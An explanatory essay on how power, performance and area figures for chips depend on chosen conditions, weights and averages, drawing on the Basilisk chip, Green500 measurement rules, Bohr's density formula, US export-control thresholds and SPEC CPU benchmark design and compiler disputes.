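# Value judgments in chip design metrics: power, performance and area

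## What power, performance and area are, and what calling them objective could mean

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Engineers compare chip designs mainly by power (how much electrical power the chip draws), performance (how fast it works) and area (how much silicon it covers), together known as PPA. Malloy (2025), in *What is PPA (Power, Performance, and Area) in Silicon Chip Design?*, an explainer from the design-software company Synopsys, calls these the three most important measures of a chip design. They are expressed in physical units such as watts, hertz and square millimetres. Whether a comparison in these units is free of opinion depends on how the numbers are produced and what a person means by calling them objective.

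### From a description to a piece of silicon

Design begins with a specification of what the chip should do and how it connects to the outside. Engineers then write code, in a language such as Verilog, that describes how data move between small memory elements, called registers, at each tick of a clock. After simulating the code to find errors, they run logic synthesis, which turns it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of ready-made cells that the chip factory supplies.

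Physical design gives a netlist its physical layout. Engineers divide the chip's surface into regions and plan the wiring that brings in power. Placement then gives each cell a position, and *Trinity* (2026) puts the number of cells at between 100,000 and 10 million. Another step builds the network that carries the clock signal to the registers, and routing draws the remaining wires in layers of metal. These steps depend heavily on one another. *OpenLayout* (2026) points out that the early division of the surface constrains the placement, which determines how crowded the wires will be and how much time the signals have to spare.

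The team then runs final checks of timing and of the factory's geometric rules, and sends the layout off for manufacture. When the chips come back, somebody has to test whether they work. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course that covers the whole process, in which students begin this last stage by checking power, clock and reset before they run any software.

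A million cells are too many to place by hand, so electronic design automation (EDA) tools do most of the work of turning a circuit description into a layout. These tools also report the layout's PPA. Most of the PPA figures a design team sees are therefore software estimates for a chip that does not exist yet.

In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) used open-source tools to take a processor capable of running Linux from code to silicon, then measured the finished chip. The chip, also called Basilisk, covers 34 square millimetres. Its estimated clock speed after synthesis was 77 megahertz (MHz), or 77 million cycles a second. The finished chip reached 62 MHz at its nominal voltage.

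### The three measures

Power has two parts. Whenever a signal changes between 0 and 1, the circuit charges or discharges the small capacitance of its wires and transistors, and this takes energy. Harris, Stine and colleagues, in *RISC-V System-on-Chip Design*, give the textbook formula for this switching power:

P = a × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The activity factor, a, is how often the circuit switches. It is 1 for a signal that rises and falls in every clock cycle, ½ for a signal that changes once per cycle, and 0 for a signal that never changes. The other part is leakage power, which is the voltage multiplied by the small current that flows through transistors even when they are supposed to be off. The importance of leakage depends on the manufacturing process. Harris and colleagues give figures for a fast adder (a circuit that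 adds two numbers), which leaks 18 nanowatts in an older 130-nanometre process and 1,060 nanowatts in a 28-nanometre one, although the energy for each addition drops from 685 to 82 femtojoules.

Capacitance follows from the design, and an engineer sets the voltage and the clock, but the activity factor, a, depends on what the chip is doing at the time. Rob Knoth of Cadence, another maker of EDA tools, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Is PPA Relevant Today?* that nobody can measure power accurately without talking about activity.

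Performance can mean clock speed, throughput (how much work the chip finishes per second) or latency (how long one piece of work takes from start to finish). A chip that handles many requests at once may have high throughput but also high latency. During design, engineers mostly look at clock speed, which is limited by the slowest signal path.

A signal leaves one register at a clock tick, passes through some gates and has to reach the next register a little before the following tick. Slack is the latest permissible arrival time minus the actual one. In an example from Harris and colleagues, the target clock period is 2 nanoseconds (ns) and the receiving register needs its input 0.13 ns before the next tick, so the signal must arrive by 1.87 ns. It arrives at 0.47 ns, which leaves a slack of 1.4 ns. If the slack is negative, the signal arrives too late and the circuit does not work at that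 clock speed.

A design has many paths, so tools condense their slacks into two figures. Worst negative slack is the slack of the slowest path, and total negative slack is the sum of the shortfalls of all the failing paths. Harris and colleagues print a real report for a small version of their teaching processor, Wally. The target period was 3.03 ns, or 330 MHz. Worst negative slack was −0.153 ns and total negative slack −57.8 ns, with 710 paths failing. If the period were lengthened by 0.153 ns, to about 3.18 ns or 314 MHz, the same circuit would have no late paths, so it would meet its timing for an engineer who can accept a clock 5 percent slower.

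Area is the amount of silicon surface a chip takes up, and engineers care about it largely as a proxy for cost. Factories make chips on silicon wafers, and more chips fit on each wafer if they are smaller. Area also affects yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because a larger chip is more likely to have a defect. When Sauter and colleagues tuned their layout tools, the chip shrank from 39 to 34 square millimetres. By area alone, that gives about a seventh more chips per wafer. Harris and colleagues also treat area as a rough guide to power, since energy use depends on the number and size of the components.

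### Why the three conflict

Suppose an engineer wants a faster chip and raises the supply voltage. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so the clock can speed up. But the energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so the chip also uses more power.

Basilisk ran at up to 62 MHz at 1.2 volts and at up to 102 MHz at 1.64 volts, a gain of 65 percent. The voltage rose by 37 percent, and its square by 87 percent. By the formula, the same work takes nearly twice the switching energy at the higher voltage, and because the clock also runs faster, switching power roughly triples. Sauter and colleagues found that the chip was most energy-efficient at 0.88 volts, the lowest voltage at which it worked, with the clock at 10 MHz. The best voltage for the same chip depends on whether its owner needs speed or battery life more.

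The choice of circuit brings area into the conflict. An adder, for example, can be small and slow or large and fast. Harris and colleagues report that, for 32-bit numbers, the smallest version takes up about a third of the area of the fastest and uses about a third of the energy. So a designer can reduce both area and power by accepting a slower circuit.

Some improvements, though, involve no trade-off. Better synthesis reduced the area of Basilisk's gates by a factor of 1.6 and made its estimated clock 2.3 times faster, and preferring that result doesn't require weighing area against speed. Once such waste is gone, the remaining designs lie on what engineers call the Pareto frontier, where improving one measure makes another worse. To choose among those designs, someone has to decide how much each measure counts.

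### Three senses of "objective"

Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, separates eight senses of "objective" and argues that none of them reduces to the others. Three are enough for chip metrics. A person who calls a PPA figure objective may mean that different people measuring get the same number, that the number describes something real, or that neither producing nor using it requires a value judgment. A value judgment is a judgment about what is better, acceptable or worth the trade-off, rather than about what is the case.

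PPA measurements are generally repeatable. Two engineers who run the same version of a tool on the same files, with the same settings, should get the same slack. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity, and her example is a multiple-choice test, which any examiner will mark the same way once the answer key exists.

Examiners can agree on a number that is wrong about the chip, though. Anyone who repeated the synthesis of Basilisk with the same files and settings should get 77 MHz again, but the silicon would still run at 62 MHz. Some gap is expected, because synthesis comes before the wires have their final routes. The gap matters when people treat the estimate as fact. *InCoder-32B* (2026), on an AI model for industrial programming, describes training with area and timing estimates from the synthesis program Yosys. It says these reflect the criteria by which a design succeeds "on real silicon".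 Sauter and colleagues also used Yosys for Basilisk, which ran a fifth slower than estimated.

Measurements on the finished chip, such as Basilisk's clock speed of 62 MHz, are more clearly objective. One of Douglas's marks of objectivity is that people can use a result to intervene reliably in the world. Clock speed meets this criterion because the chip can run faster when the voltage is raised, as physics predicts.

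A metric can be objective in both of the other senses and still depend on value judgments. Each slack in the Wally report depends on a target clock period, which the designers wrote into a constraints file before the tool ran. The tool checks paths against that target, but the physics of silicon doesn't determine whether the target should be 330 MHz or 314 MHz. Somebody judged that the higher speed was worth aiming for, and 710 paths "fail" relative to that judgment. Malloy, writing for a company that sells such tools, says openly that the designer specifies the PPA constraints and the tool searches for a design that meets them. Douglas argues that fixed procedures in general remove individual judgment but "in no way" eliminate values, because the values are already in the rules and thresholds.

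*Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples of measurement that can be compared with power, performance and area. The height of the Eiffel Tower, 324 metres, presupposes a unit and some conventions about instruments, but it does not depend on who measures it. A consumer price index also follows fixed rules, and the Nixon administration tied social security payments to it to take party politics out of the increases. Yet the index rests on a contestable ethical assumption, that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her. Area is close to the tower's height. Power is closer to the index, because somebody has to choose the pattern of activity that a power figure assumes, much as somebody has to choose the basket of goods for a price index. Even with area, an engineer makes a value judgment when she counts the smaller chip as better, because she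 has a purpose in mind, usually reducing cost.

The definition of "value" above is broad, covering commercial priorities as well as ethical ones. One might object that it is too broad, since picking a clock speed is a business decision and hardly a moral one. Koskinen, in *Values and Objectivity*, notes that writers on values in science use the word in "alarmingly many ways", and many of the judgments behind a PPA figure are indeed of no moral interest. But a choice between longer battery life and faster response, or between a cheaper chip and a more reliable one, affects people who had no part in it and who can't tell from the final figure that anyone made a choice.

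Showing that values enter PPA somewhere would also prove too little. Koskinen reports that philosophers of science have almost unanimously given up the idea that objective research must be free of values. Even defenders of that ideal allowed values to guide which questions researchers ask and how people use the answers, so they could accept that a company's priorities led it to want a fast chip. The more specific question is where human priorities enter PPA, if they do, and how much they change the results. If a choice of test conditions shifts every design's figure by the same few percent, the ranking stays the same. But if another equally defensible choice puts a different design first, the ranking depends as much on who chose the conditions as on the chips.

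The answer also matters to an argument about artificial intelligence. *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, a forum post, proposes design programs so limited that they are "inherently safe". These programs generate candidates, score them with a numerical metric and keep the best. Chip design already has such metrics, so by the same reasoning it can look like a safe task for powerful AI.

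## The conditions under which each quantity is measured

A program that ranks chip designs needs a single figure for each design's power, speed and area, but no chip has just one value for each. The same silicon draws more power when it is hot or busy and can run faster at a higher voltage, and a chip's area depends partly on the speed its designers aimed for. Somebody has to fix these conditions before the designs can be compared.

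### Power

Of the conditions an engineer controls directly, voltage has the largest effect, as Basilisk showed. Design teams have usually picked a voltage early and optimised everything else around it. Chuang (2021), writing for Synopsys, describes tools that let a team search many voltages for the one that best suits a design. He reports power savings of up to 15 percent among early customers, which is the vendor's own figure. The power reported at a design's operating voltage therefore depends on how thoroughly the team searched for a better one.

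Temperature affects measured power because hot transistors leak more current and cooling also takes power. In *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements*, Scogland, Azose and colleagues studied L-CSC, a supercomputer that does most of its work on graphics processors (GPUs). Fan power in each node, one of the separate computers that make up the machine, varied by more than 100 watts with temperature and load. This changed the measured efficiency far more than differences between the GPUs did.

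The GPUs did differ, though, because small manufacturing imperfections make some chips leak more current than others of the same model. The maker therefore stores in each chip the voltage it needs at a given clock speed. At default settings, the L-CSC nodes whose chips needed a higher voltage were slightly less efficient. Across six other large machines, the standard deviation of individual nodes' power was between 1.5 and 3 percent of the average. That is small, but Scogland and colleagues point out that software can read the stored voltages, so an owner could measure only the best chips and report a result that is too good.

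The last condition is activity, which the seller often chooses. Codasip, which licenses ready-made processor designs for customers to build into their own chips, warns in *Why you should stop asking for PPA* that the power figure in a brochure reflects activity the vendor chose, and asks how standard that activity is. It also describes a less obvious trick. A vendor can leave out optional features when it reports area and power but include them when it reports performance, so that no single chip has all three numbers, even if each is correct.

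Even when the other measurement conditions are fixed, an engineer has to specify whether a power figure is typical, sustained or peak. Typical power is the average over ordinary use, and it determines battery life and electricity bills. Sustained power is what the chip draws under a heavy load that lasts for minutes or hours, and the cooling system has to remove the resulting heat. Peak power may last only milliseconds, but the power supply must still deliver it. Phone buyers care mostly about typical power, while data centre operators care about all three.

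The power rating that processor makers print on the box is usually thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat that the cooling must be able to remove. Each maker decides which conditions this covers. Intel now calls its version processor base power and defines it as average power at the chip's base clock speed on a demanding workload that Intel specifies. For the Core Ultra 9 285K, a 2024 desktop processor, Intel lists a base power of 125 watts and a maximum turbo power of 250 watts. Turbo means the chip runs above its base speed when temperature and current allow. Dividing the processor's speed in turbo by 125 watts would make it look up to twice as efficient as it is.

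### Which part of the machine, and when

The Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, shows how far such choices can move a result. Entrants run a standard program called Linpack, which solves a large system of equations, and divide the calculations per second by the power in watts. Large machines draw megawatts, and few sites can meter all of that at once, so Level 1, the lowest of the three permitted levels of measurement, required entrants to measure only 1/64 of the computing nodes (and at least 2 kilowatts) and scale the result up. The measurement could leave out the network and had to cover only about a fifth of the main part of the run, anywhere outside its first and last tenths.

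Measuring power over only part of a run made little difference on older machines. Colosse, a Canadian system without GPUs, drew almost constant power for seven hours, and its averages for the first fifth, the last fifth and the whole run were within 0.25 percent of one another. GPU machines draw less power towards the end of a run, because the remaining problem shrinks and the processors have less to do. L-CSC averaged 63.9 kilowatts in the first fifth, 46.8 in the last fifth and 59.1 over the whole run.

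Some entrants noticed that they could improve their score by choosing the interval over which they measured power, which the rules allowed. For the list of November 2013, the team behind the Japanese machine TSUBAME-KFC picked the most favourable interval and cut its measured power by 10.9 percent, which raises the efficiency score by about 12 percent. Scogland and colleagues report that L-CSC, which led the list a year later, could have improved its score by 23.9 percent in the same way. That is more than its lead over the machine in third place, which was less than 20 percent.

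The method also left open which nodes to measure. The EE HPC Working Group (2014), which wrote it, put the question on a slide as "Which 64th of the machine?" Measuring a fixed fraction also gives less accurate estimates for smaller machines. If the power of individual nodes varies by 2 percent, measuring 1/64 of a machine with 18,688 nodes, or 292 nodes, is enough to estimate the total to within 0.2 percent. For a machine with 210 nodes, 1/64 is only 4 nodes, and the same variation can produce an error of up to 3.2 percent.

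Scogland and colleagues proposed measuring the whole main part of the run, on at least 16 nodes or 10 percent of them, whichever is more. The working group adopted both changes, and the Green500 was to apply them from late 2015. The number 16 comes from a standard formula for the size of a random sample:

n = (1.96 × s / e)²

Here s is the standard deviation of node power as a share of the average, e is the largest error one will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent certainty. If s is 3 percent and e is 1.5 percent, n is 15.4, or 16 whole nodes. If e is 1 percent, n is 35, and at half a percent it is about 137. The formula is mathematics and s is measured, but somebody has to choose the certainty and the error. Scogland and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reasonable "depends a great deal on perspective".

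A rule that demands better equipment may make comparisons fairer but reduce the number of machines compared. The old rules were easy to meet partly to encourage more sites to measure power at all. Of the 267 power figures on the November 2014 list, 233 were derived from other numbers rather than measured, and only 6 met a standard higher than Level 1.

Choosing the measurement interval is different from tuning the machine. The L-CSC team searched for the most efficient setting for Linpack and ran its GPUs at 774 MHz instead of the default 900. This reduced the energy used per calculation, although an owner with other programs to run might prefer a different setting. Moving the measurement to the end of the run, however, doesn't change how much energy the machine uses.

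### Speed

A timing report also depends on assumptions. The tool calculates how long a signal takes on each path for an assumed voltage, temperature and quality of silicon, and a team that wants more safety margin assumes worse conditions. Even if two teams agree on these assumptions and on the target clock, they can disagree about which layout is faster, because there are two common ways to summarise the late paths.

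Two hypothetical layouts have a target clock period of 1,000 picoseconds (ps), or a frequency of 1 gigahertz. Layout A has one late path, which misses the target by 100 ps. Layout B has fifty late paths, each of which misses it by 10 ps.

| | Late paths | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack | Clock at which every path is on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 1 | −100 ps | −100 ps | 909 MHz |
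| Layout B | 50 | −10 ps | −500 ps | 990 MHz |

Layout B is ten times better by worst negative slack and five times worse by total negative slack. Both figures are correct. If the company can sell a chip that runs 1 percent below its target, B is nearly finished and A is not. If the chip has to reach 1 gigahertz, the choice depends on which layout is easier to repair. B's fifty small delays may disappear when the tool swaps in slightly faster cells, or A's one long path may be easier to redesign by hand.

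Chuang notes that the usual method checks each path on its own, although manufacturing variation makes delays differ considerably from chip to chip in advanced processes, especially at low voltage. With fifty paths close to the limit, at least one is more likely to be slower than predicted on a given chip. A design program that minimises worst slack will choose B, and one that minimises total slack will choose A. Whoever picks the summary is guessing what the team will do next.

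### Area

The area of a finished chip is easy to measure, but the area of a design depends on the targets its engineers set. According to Codasip, varying the target clock speed can change a design's gate count by as much as a factor of ten. The design tool uses more and larger gates as it tries to meet a higher target. An area figure for a processor design is therefore meaningful only alongside the target clock speed.

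Comparing factories is harder still, since they don't all make the same chips. For decades the industry named each manufacturing process after a length, such as 90, 65 or 45 nanometres. Each name was about 0.7 times the one before, which meant half the area per transistor and so twice the density. In 2017 Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, complained that some companies had gone on shrinking the names with little or no gain in density. Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, proposed that every chip maker publish its density by the same formula:

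density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

A two-input NAND gate is one of the smallest logic cells, with four transistors. A scan flip-flop is a much larger cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. Transistor density is given in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

The formula has advantages over the older method, which multiplied transistor spacing by wire spacing. SemiWiki describes a change in Intel's 10-nanometre process that removed one of the two inactive strips at the border between cells. This made layouts about 20 percent denser, which a measure of transistor spacing would not have reflected. Bohr also had good reason not to divide a finished chip's transistor count by its area, because that figure depends heavily on how much memory the designers included and how fast they wanted the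 chip to be.

The weights are much less well supported. Bohr says only that 0.6 and 0.4 reflect the ratio of very small to very large cells in typical designs. He gives no survey of designs and doesn't say whether the ratio is of cell counts or areas. The formula gives the true density of a block if NAND gates cover 60 percent of its area. But if NAND gates make up 60 percent of the cells, and a flip-flop is six times as large as a NAND gate, the NAND gates cover only 20 percent of the area and the weights should be 0.2 and 0.8.

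The choice of weights can change which of two processes scores higher. Suppose one process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre in NAND gates and 80 million in flip-flops, while another fits 88 million and 95 million. The first scores higher with Bohr's weights, by 92 to 90.8. The second scores higher with equal weights, by 91.5 to 90, and with weights of 0.2 for NAND gates and 0.8 for flip-flops, by 93.6 to 84. Real processes may differ less from one cell to another, in which case the weights would hardly matter, but readers can't determine this from the single number.

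The formula leaves out memory. Bohr suggested reporting the size of a memory cell separately, since chips vary so much in how much memory they contain. That is fair, as long as people read both numbers. If a hypothetical chip is 70 percent memory and 30 percent logic by area, moving it to a process with twice the logic density but the same memory cells halves the logic area and shrinks the whole chip by only 15 percent. A customer who had seen only the logic density figure would have expected the chip to shrink by 50 percent.

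Rivals had reason to be suspicious of Intel's proposal. Merritt (2017), in *Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks*, called it "somewhat self-serving", but also suspected that Intel was ahead in density and that its competitors did not want to admit it. Bohr had presented the formula as an old one that deserved a revival. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* praises what the formula measures but says its writers had never heard of it. Intel's interest explains why it would campaign for a density standard at that moment, though it doesn't make the formula wrong. Density is also only part of what a customer buys. Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Compare Chips* points out that some dense chips get too hot to use all their transistors at once.

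### Area in export law

American officials also divide performance by area when restricting exports of powerful AI chips. A chip's classification depends partly on the result, called "performance density", and can affect whether a company may sell the chip abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives the definitions in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

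The calculation begins with total processing performance (TPP). An official takes the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, doubles it, and multiplies by the number of bits in the inputs. A chip that performs 150 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add operations per second has a TPP of 4,800. The peak rate is the highest that the manufacturer claims, so the calculation doesn't depend on the chip's speed when running an actual program. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

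A data-centre chip falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. A lower class, 3A090.b, catches some less dense chips. Consider three invented data-centre chips that all have a TPP of 2,000:

| Area | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm² | 6.67 | 3A090.a |
| 500 mm² | 4.00 | 3A090.b |
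| 700 mm² | 2.86 | neither |

All three chips compute equally fast. An engineer would normally prefer the smallest, but it is the most tightly controlled. The density test makes sense if the worry is that buyers will combine many small chips, each below the limit for total performance, into a powerful system.

The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the whole area of every logic die (a die is a single piece of silicon) made on a process with non-planar transistors, which have a raised structure and are standard in advanced chips. It excludes separate memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon to the package. It does count memory on the logic die itself, whereas Bohr's density formula leaves memory out because it serves a different purpose.

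Performance density was still part of the rules in late 2026. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a legal note from 30 November, describes 3A090.a as covering chips that meet thresholds for both total processing performance and performance density. The rules had changed mainly in where they apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew a worldwide licence requirement that dated from January 2025 and had never been enforced. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting conditions.

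The same rule has been in force since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Its threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to 2,500 chips of 4,800 each, and does not take area into account. The limits that the bureau set in January for considering exports to China case by case also omit area. They are a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Officials can evidently change which quantities matter when their policy changes, even though the chips are the same.

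### Conventions, predictions and choices that favour somebody

Some of these decisions are only conventions. The TPP formula includes a factor of two because the industry usually counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If officials counted them as one, every chip's TPP would halve, and they could halve the thresholds to cover exactly the same chips.

Bohr's weights are a prediction about use, since they assume a typical mix of cells. The workload behind a TDP figure is also a prediction about use, as is the preference for worst or total slack, which depends on whether the team will accept a slower clock. People can check these predictions and may find them wrong. For example, a customer who knows the mix of cells in her own chip can replace Bohr's 0.6 and 0.4 with more accurate weights.

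Other choices favour some parties over others. The TSUBAME-KFC team gained by its choice of interval, and a vendor gains when it leaves features out of its area figure but includes them in its speed figure. The government openly says that the export thresholds are meant to disadvantage certain buyers, so people can at least argue about whether the policy is right.

A decision can also move from one group to another. The Green500 originally allowed a short measurement for convenience, based on the prediction that power stays level during a run. That prediction was wrong for GPU machines, so people could get a better result by measuring late in the run.

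## Choosing the workloads and averaging the results

Processors with the same clock speed can finish different amounts of work per cycle, and the one that compresses files fastest may be slow at simulating an ocean. A buyer therefore can't predict from clock speed alone how long a processor will take to do her work. Manufacturers and buyers instead compare processors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs with rules for running them and for turning the run times into a score. Whoever designs a benchmark has to choose the programs and decide how to average the run times of programs that have little in common.

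### Who picks the programs

SPEC CPU is the standard benchmark for general-purpose processors. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and government agencies, produces it. SPEC (2026) released the current version, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May, replacing the 2017 version. A committee looked at more than 70 applications, kept 38 and turned them into 52 benchmarks, including a chess engine, a Python interpreter, an ocean model and two compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions).

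The committee's members are AMD, Ampere Computing, Arm, Dell, HPE, IBM, IEIT Systems, Intel, NVIDIA, Oracle and SiFive. All eleven sell chips, chip designs or computers, so each has an interest in the scores. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, the committee's chair, Silber-Chaussumier, argues that members gain more from a fair test than from a skewed one. A chair could be expected to say this, but each company's rivals also sit on the committee and would object to a program that favoured that company.

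Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU*, report that the committee often rejects programs that seem tuned for one member's chips and avoids small test programs written by members. It also ran a public search, with rewards of up to $9,000, and 24 of the 33 programs it received this way ended up in the benchmark. These precautions guard fairly well against bias towards one company, but less well against preferences that all the members share or the omission of kinds of work that none of them has in mind.

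The committee's strictest requirement is that every machine does the same work and gets the same answer. HiGHS, a program that solves optimisation problems, failed this test because different machines can reach the same solution through different steps. The code must also run on any type of processor, so the committee removes code written by hand for particular chips. That ruled out llama.cpp, a program for running large language models. Without its hand-tuned code, it spent 95 percent of its time in one inefficient loop and no longer behaved like the program people use. The committee excluded standard encryption and two codecs for internet video and audio for similar reasons.

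SPEC CPU therefore poorly represents the kinds of work that programmers have tuned most carefully. A committee that cared more about matching everyday use could have let each company supply its own tuned code and accepted a looser comparison. Madhav and colleagues say the committee will consider allowing optional libraries of tuned code in future.

The choice of programs also determines how much each kind of work counts. SPEC divides its benchmarks into four suites, each with its own score, and every program in a suite counts equally. One suite has 14 "integer" programs, which do little arithmetic with fractions. Two of these play board games, two simulate networks, three design or simulate computer hardware, and one is a database. Board games therefore count twice as much as databases in this suite's score. Anyone who relies on the score accepts that ratio, even though the committee may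 never have intended it.

Even sorting programs into integer and floating-point suites required some judgment. A program counts as integer if fewer than 1 percent of its instructions are floating-point (arithmetic with fractions), and as floating-point if more than 10 percent are. Many candidates fell in between, and the committee decided those case by case, partly by which type the program's users considered it to be.

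### From run times to a score

SPEC supplies the programs as source code, and the tester chooses a compiler and its settings. For the "base" score, the tester must use the same settings for all programs in the same language, with a few exceptions. For the optional "peak" score, the tester may tune the settings for each program. One result that SPEC (2021) published for the older benchmark has a base score of 11.8 and a peak score of 12.0. The tester had set that machine to use extra power for better performance, so it might run slower with power-saving settings.

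The tester runs each program three times and keeps the median time, or runs it twice and keeps the slower time. SPEC assumes in its rules that testers are honest. It employs no independent auditor, but it encourages testers to submit their results for review by other members.

The next step is to compare each time with a reference machine, a Lenovo server with an Ampere processor from 2018. SPEC gives the example of a program that plays Othello, which took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 seconds on a newer one. Dividing the first time by the second gives a ratio of 12.7. The suite's score is the geometric mean of these ratios. For n programs, SPEC multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root:

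score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Ampere sits on the committee, but using its chip as the reference gives it no advantage. Because the scores are geometric means, the reference times cancel when a buyer divides one machine's score by another's. Any other reference machine would therefore leave the ranking and the relative scores unchanged. Other averages lack this property.

### Four run times and several winners

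Suppose two machines each run two programs:

| | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 40 s | 20 s |
| Total | 50 s | 40 s |

Y takes twice as long as X on program 1 and half as long on program 2. If a reviewer uses X as the reference and divides Y's times by X's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so Y looks 25 percent slower. If the reviewer uses Y as the reference, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, the average is again 1.25, and X looks 25 percent slower. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, has a more extreme example, in which each of two computers appears 5.05 times as fast as the other.

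Machine X runs program 1 in 10 seconds and program 2 in 40 seconds, while machine Y runs each in 20 seconds. The ratios of Y's times to X's are 2 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is 1, so the machines tie by that method. By total time, Y is faster, at 40 seconds to X's 50. But if the owner runs program 1 three times for every run of program 2, X is faster, at 70 seconds to Y's 80.

The two averages that seem to contradict each other are both correct, but for different mixes of work. Averaging the ratios to X gives the programs equal weight, as if each took up the same amount of time on X. That would require running program 1 four times for each run of program 2. X would then need 80 seconds and Y would need 100, which is 25 percent more. Averaging the ratios to Y assumes that the programs take equal time on Y, as they do when each runs once. Y then needs 40 seconds and X needs 50. So a reviewer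 who picks a reference machine and averages in this way is also deciding how often each program runs, probably without noticing.

### The dispute over means

Engineers have argued about averages since at least 1986, when Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for results that are ratios to a reference machine. Smith objected in 1988 that it can mislead readers about how long the work takes. In Smith's example, one computer needs 1 second for the first program and 1,000 for the second, while another needs 10 and 100. The geometric mean is about 31.6 seconds for both computers, but the first computer finishes the two programs in 1,001 seconds and the second in 110.

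Smith preferred the harmonic mean of a computer's speeds on the programs, which is the number of programs divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the speeds. When every program does the same amount of work, this mean ranks computers exactly as total time does. The University of Utah lecture slides *Metrics to Evaluate Performance* make the related criticism that the geometric mean of processing rates doesn't correspond to the run time of any real workload.

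*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make programs faster, includes the general formula that connects harmonic means with total time:

overall speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

Here s is the speedup on each program and w is that program's share of the original total time. In the example above, moving from X to Y gives speedups of 0.5 and 2, and the programs' shares of X's time are 0.2 and 0.8. The formula gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.4), or 1.25, which is the 50 seconds on X divided by the 40 on Y. With equal weights of 0.5, the result is 0.8 and Y becomes the slower machine. Nobody disputes the formula, but the weights reflect a particular user's workload.

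Eeckhout reopened the argument in 2024 by calling for harmonic means in place of the geometric mean. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) replies that this treats a benchmark's programs as a single job, run one after another, where only the total matters. The objection is fair for SPEC CPU, since hardly anyone waits for a chess engine, a compiler and a network simulator to finish in sequence. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when relative changes matter, because it gives a 10 percent gain the same weight in every program. When absolute amounts of time or work matter, the arithmetic or harmonic mean is correct, depending on what the engineer measured.

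Nematallah hopes to answer the question "once and for all" and criticises some earlier work for relying on intuition instead of mathematics. But the first step in the method is to decide what to maximise and whether relative or absolute changes matter more, and that decision can't be derived mathematically.

*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) weights programs by their running time, on the grounds that the aim is to reduce absolute time. It compares a program that runs for three days and becomes 5 percent faster with one that runs for three seconds and becomes three times as fast. The plain average of the two speedups is about 2, although the total time falls by less than 5 percent. Weighting by running time makes sense for a computing centre that runs each program once, but someone who waits for the three-second program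 hundreds of times a day may reasonably care more about that one.

In practice, the choice of mean often makes little difference, but it can change which of two close competitors a buyer would rank higher. Nematallah compared the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPEC results for more than 9,000 machines and found them strongly correlated. In one of the exceptions, a Supermicro machine had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC machine, but the NEC's harmonic mean was 19 percent higher. *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish textbook, compares two computers on 12 programs. Their geometric means are almost identical, at 9.60 and 9.59, but the first computer leads by 6 percent on the harmonic mean and the second by 5 percent on the arithmetic mean.

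All these averages also allow a gain on one program to make up for a loss on another. *Accelerate Bench* describes a change that slows one program to three-quarters of its original speed and makes another 1,000 times as fast. Even the harmonic mean, which limits the effect of very large gains, shows an overall speedup of about 1.5. If the two programs belong to different people, the person whose program slowed down is worse off. Anyone who thinks no user should be made worse off has to add that as a separate condition.

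### Tuning a compiler for the test

A company can also raise its scores without changing the chip, by improving the compiler. In 2024 SPEC ruled against an Intel compiler's optimization of a program in the 2017 benchmark that converts XML documents. In a notice included in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, SPEC wrote that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with "narrow applicability".

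Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC attached notices to more than 2,600 published results and stopped publishing new ones that used that version of the compiler. Most came from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. One was for a Dell server, although the compiler was Intel's. SPEC found the problem in an internal audit, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*.

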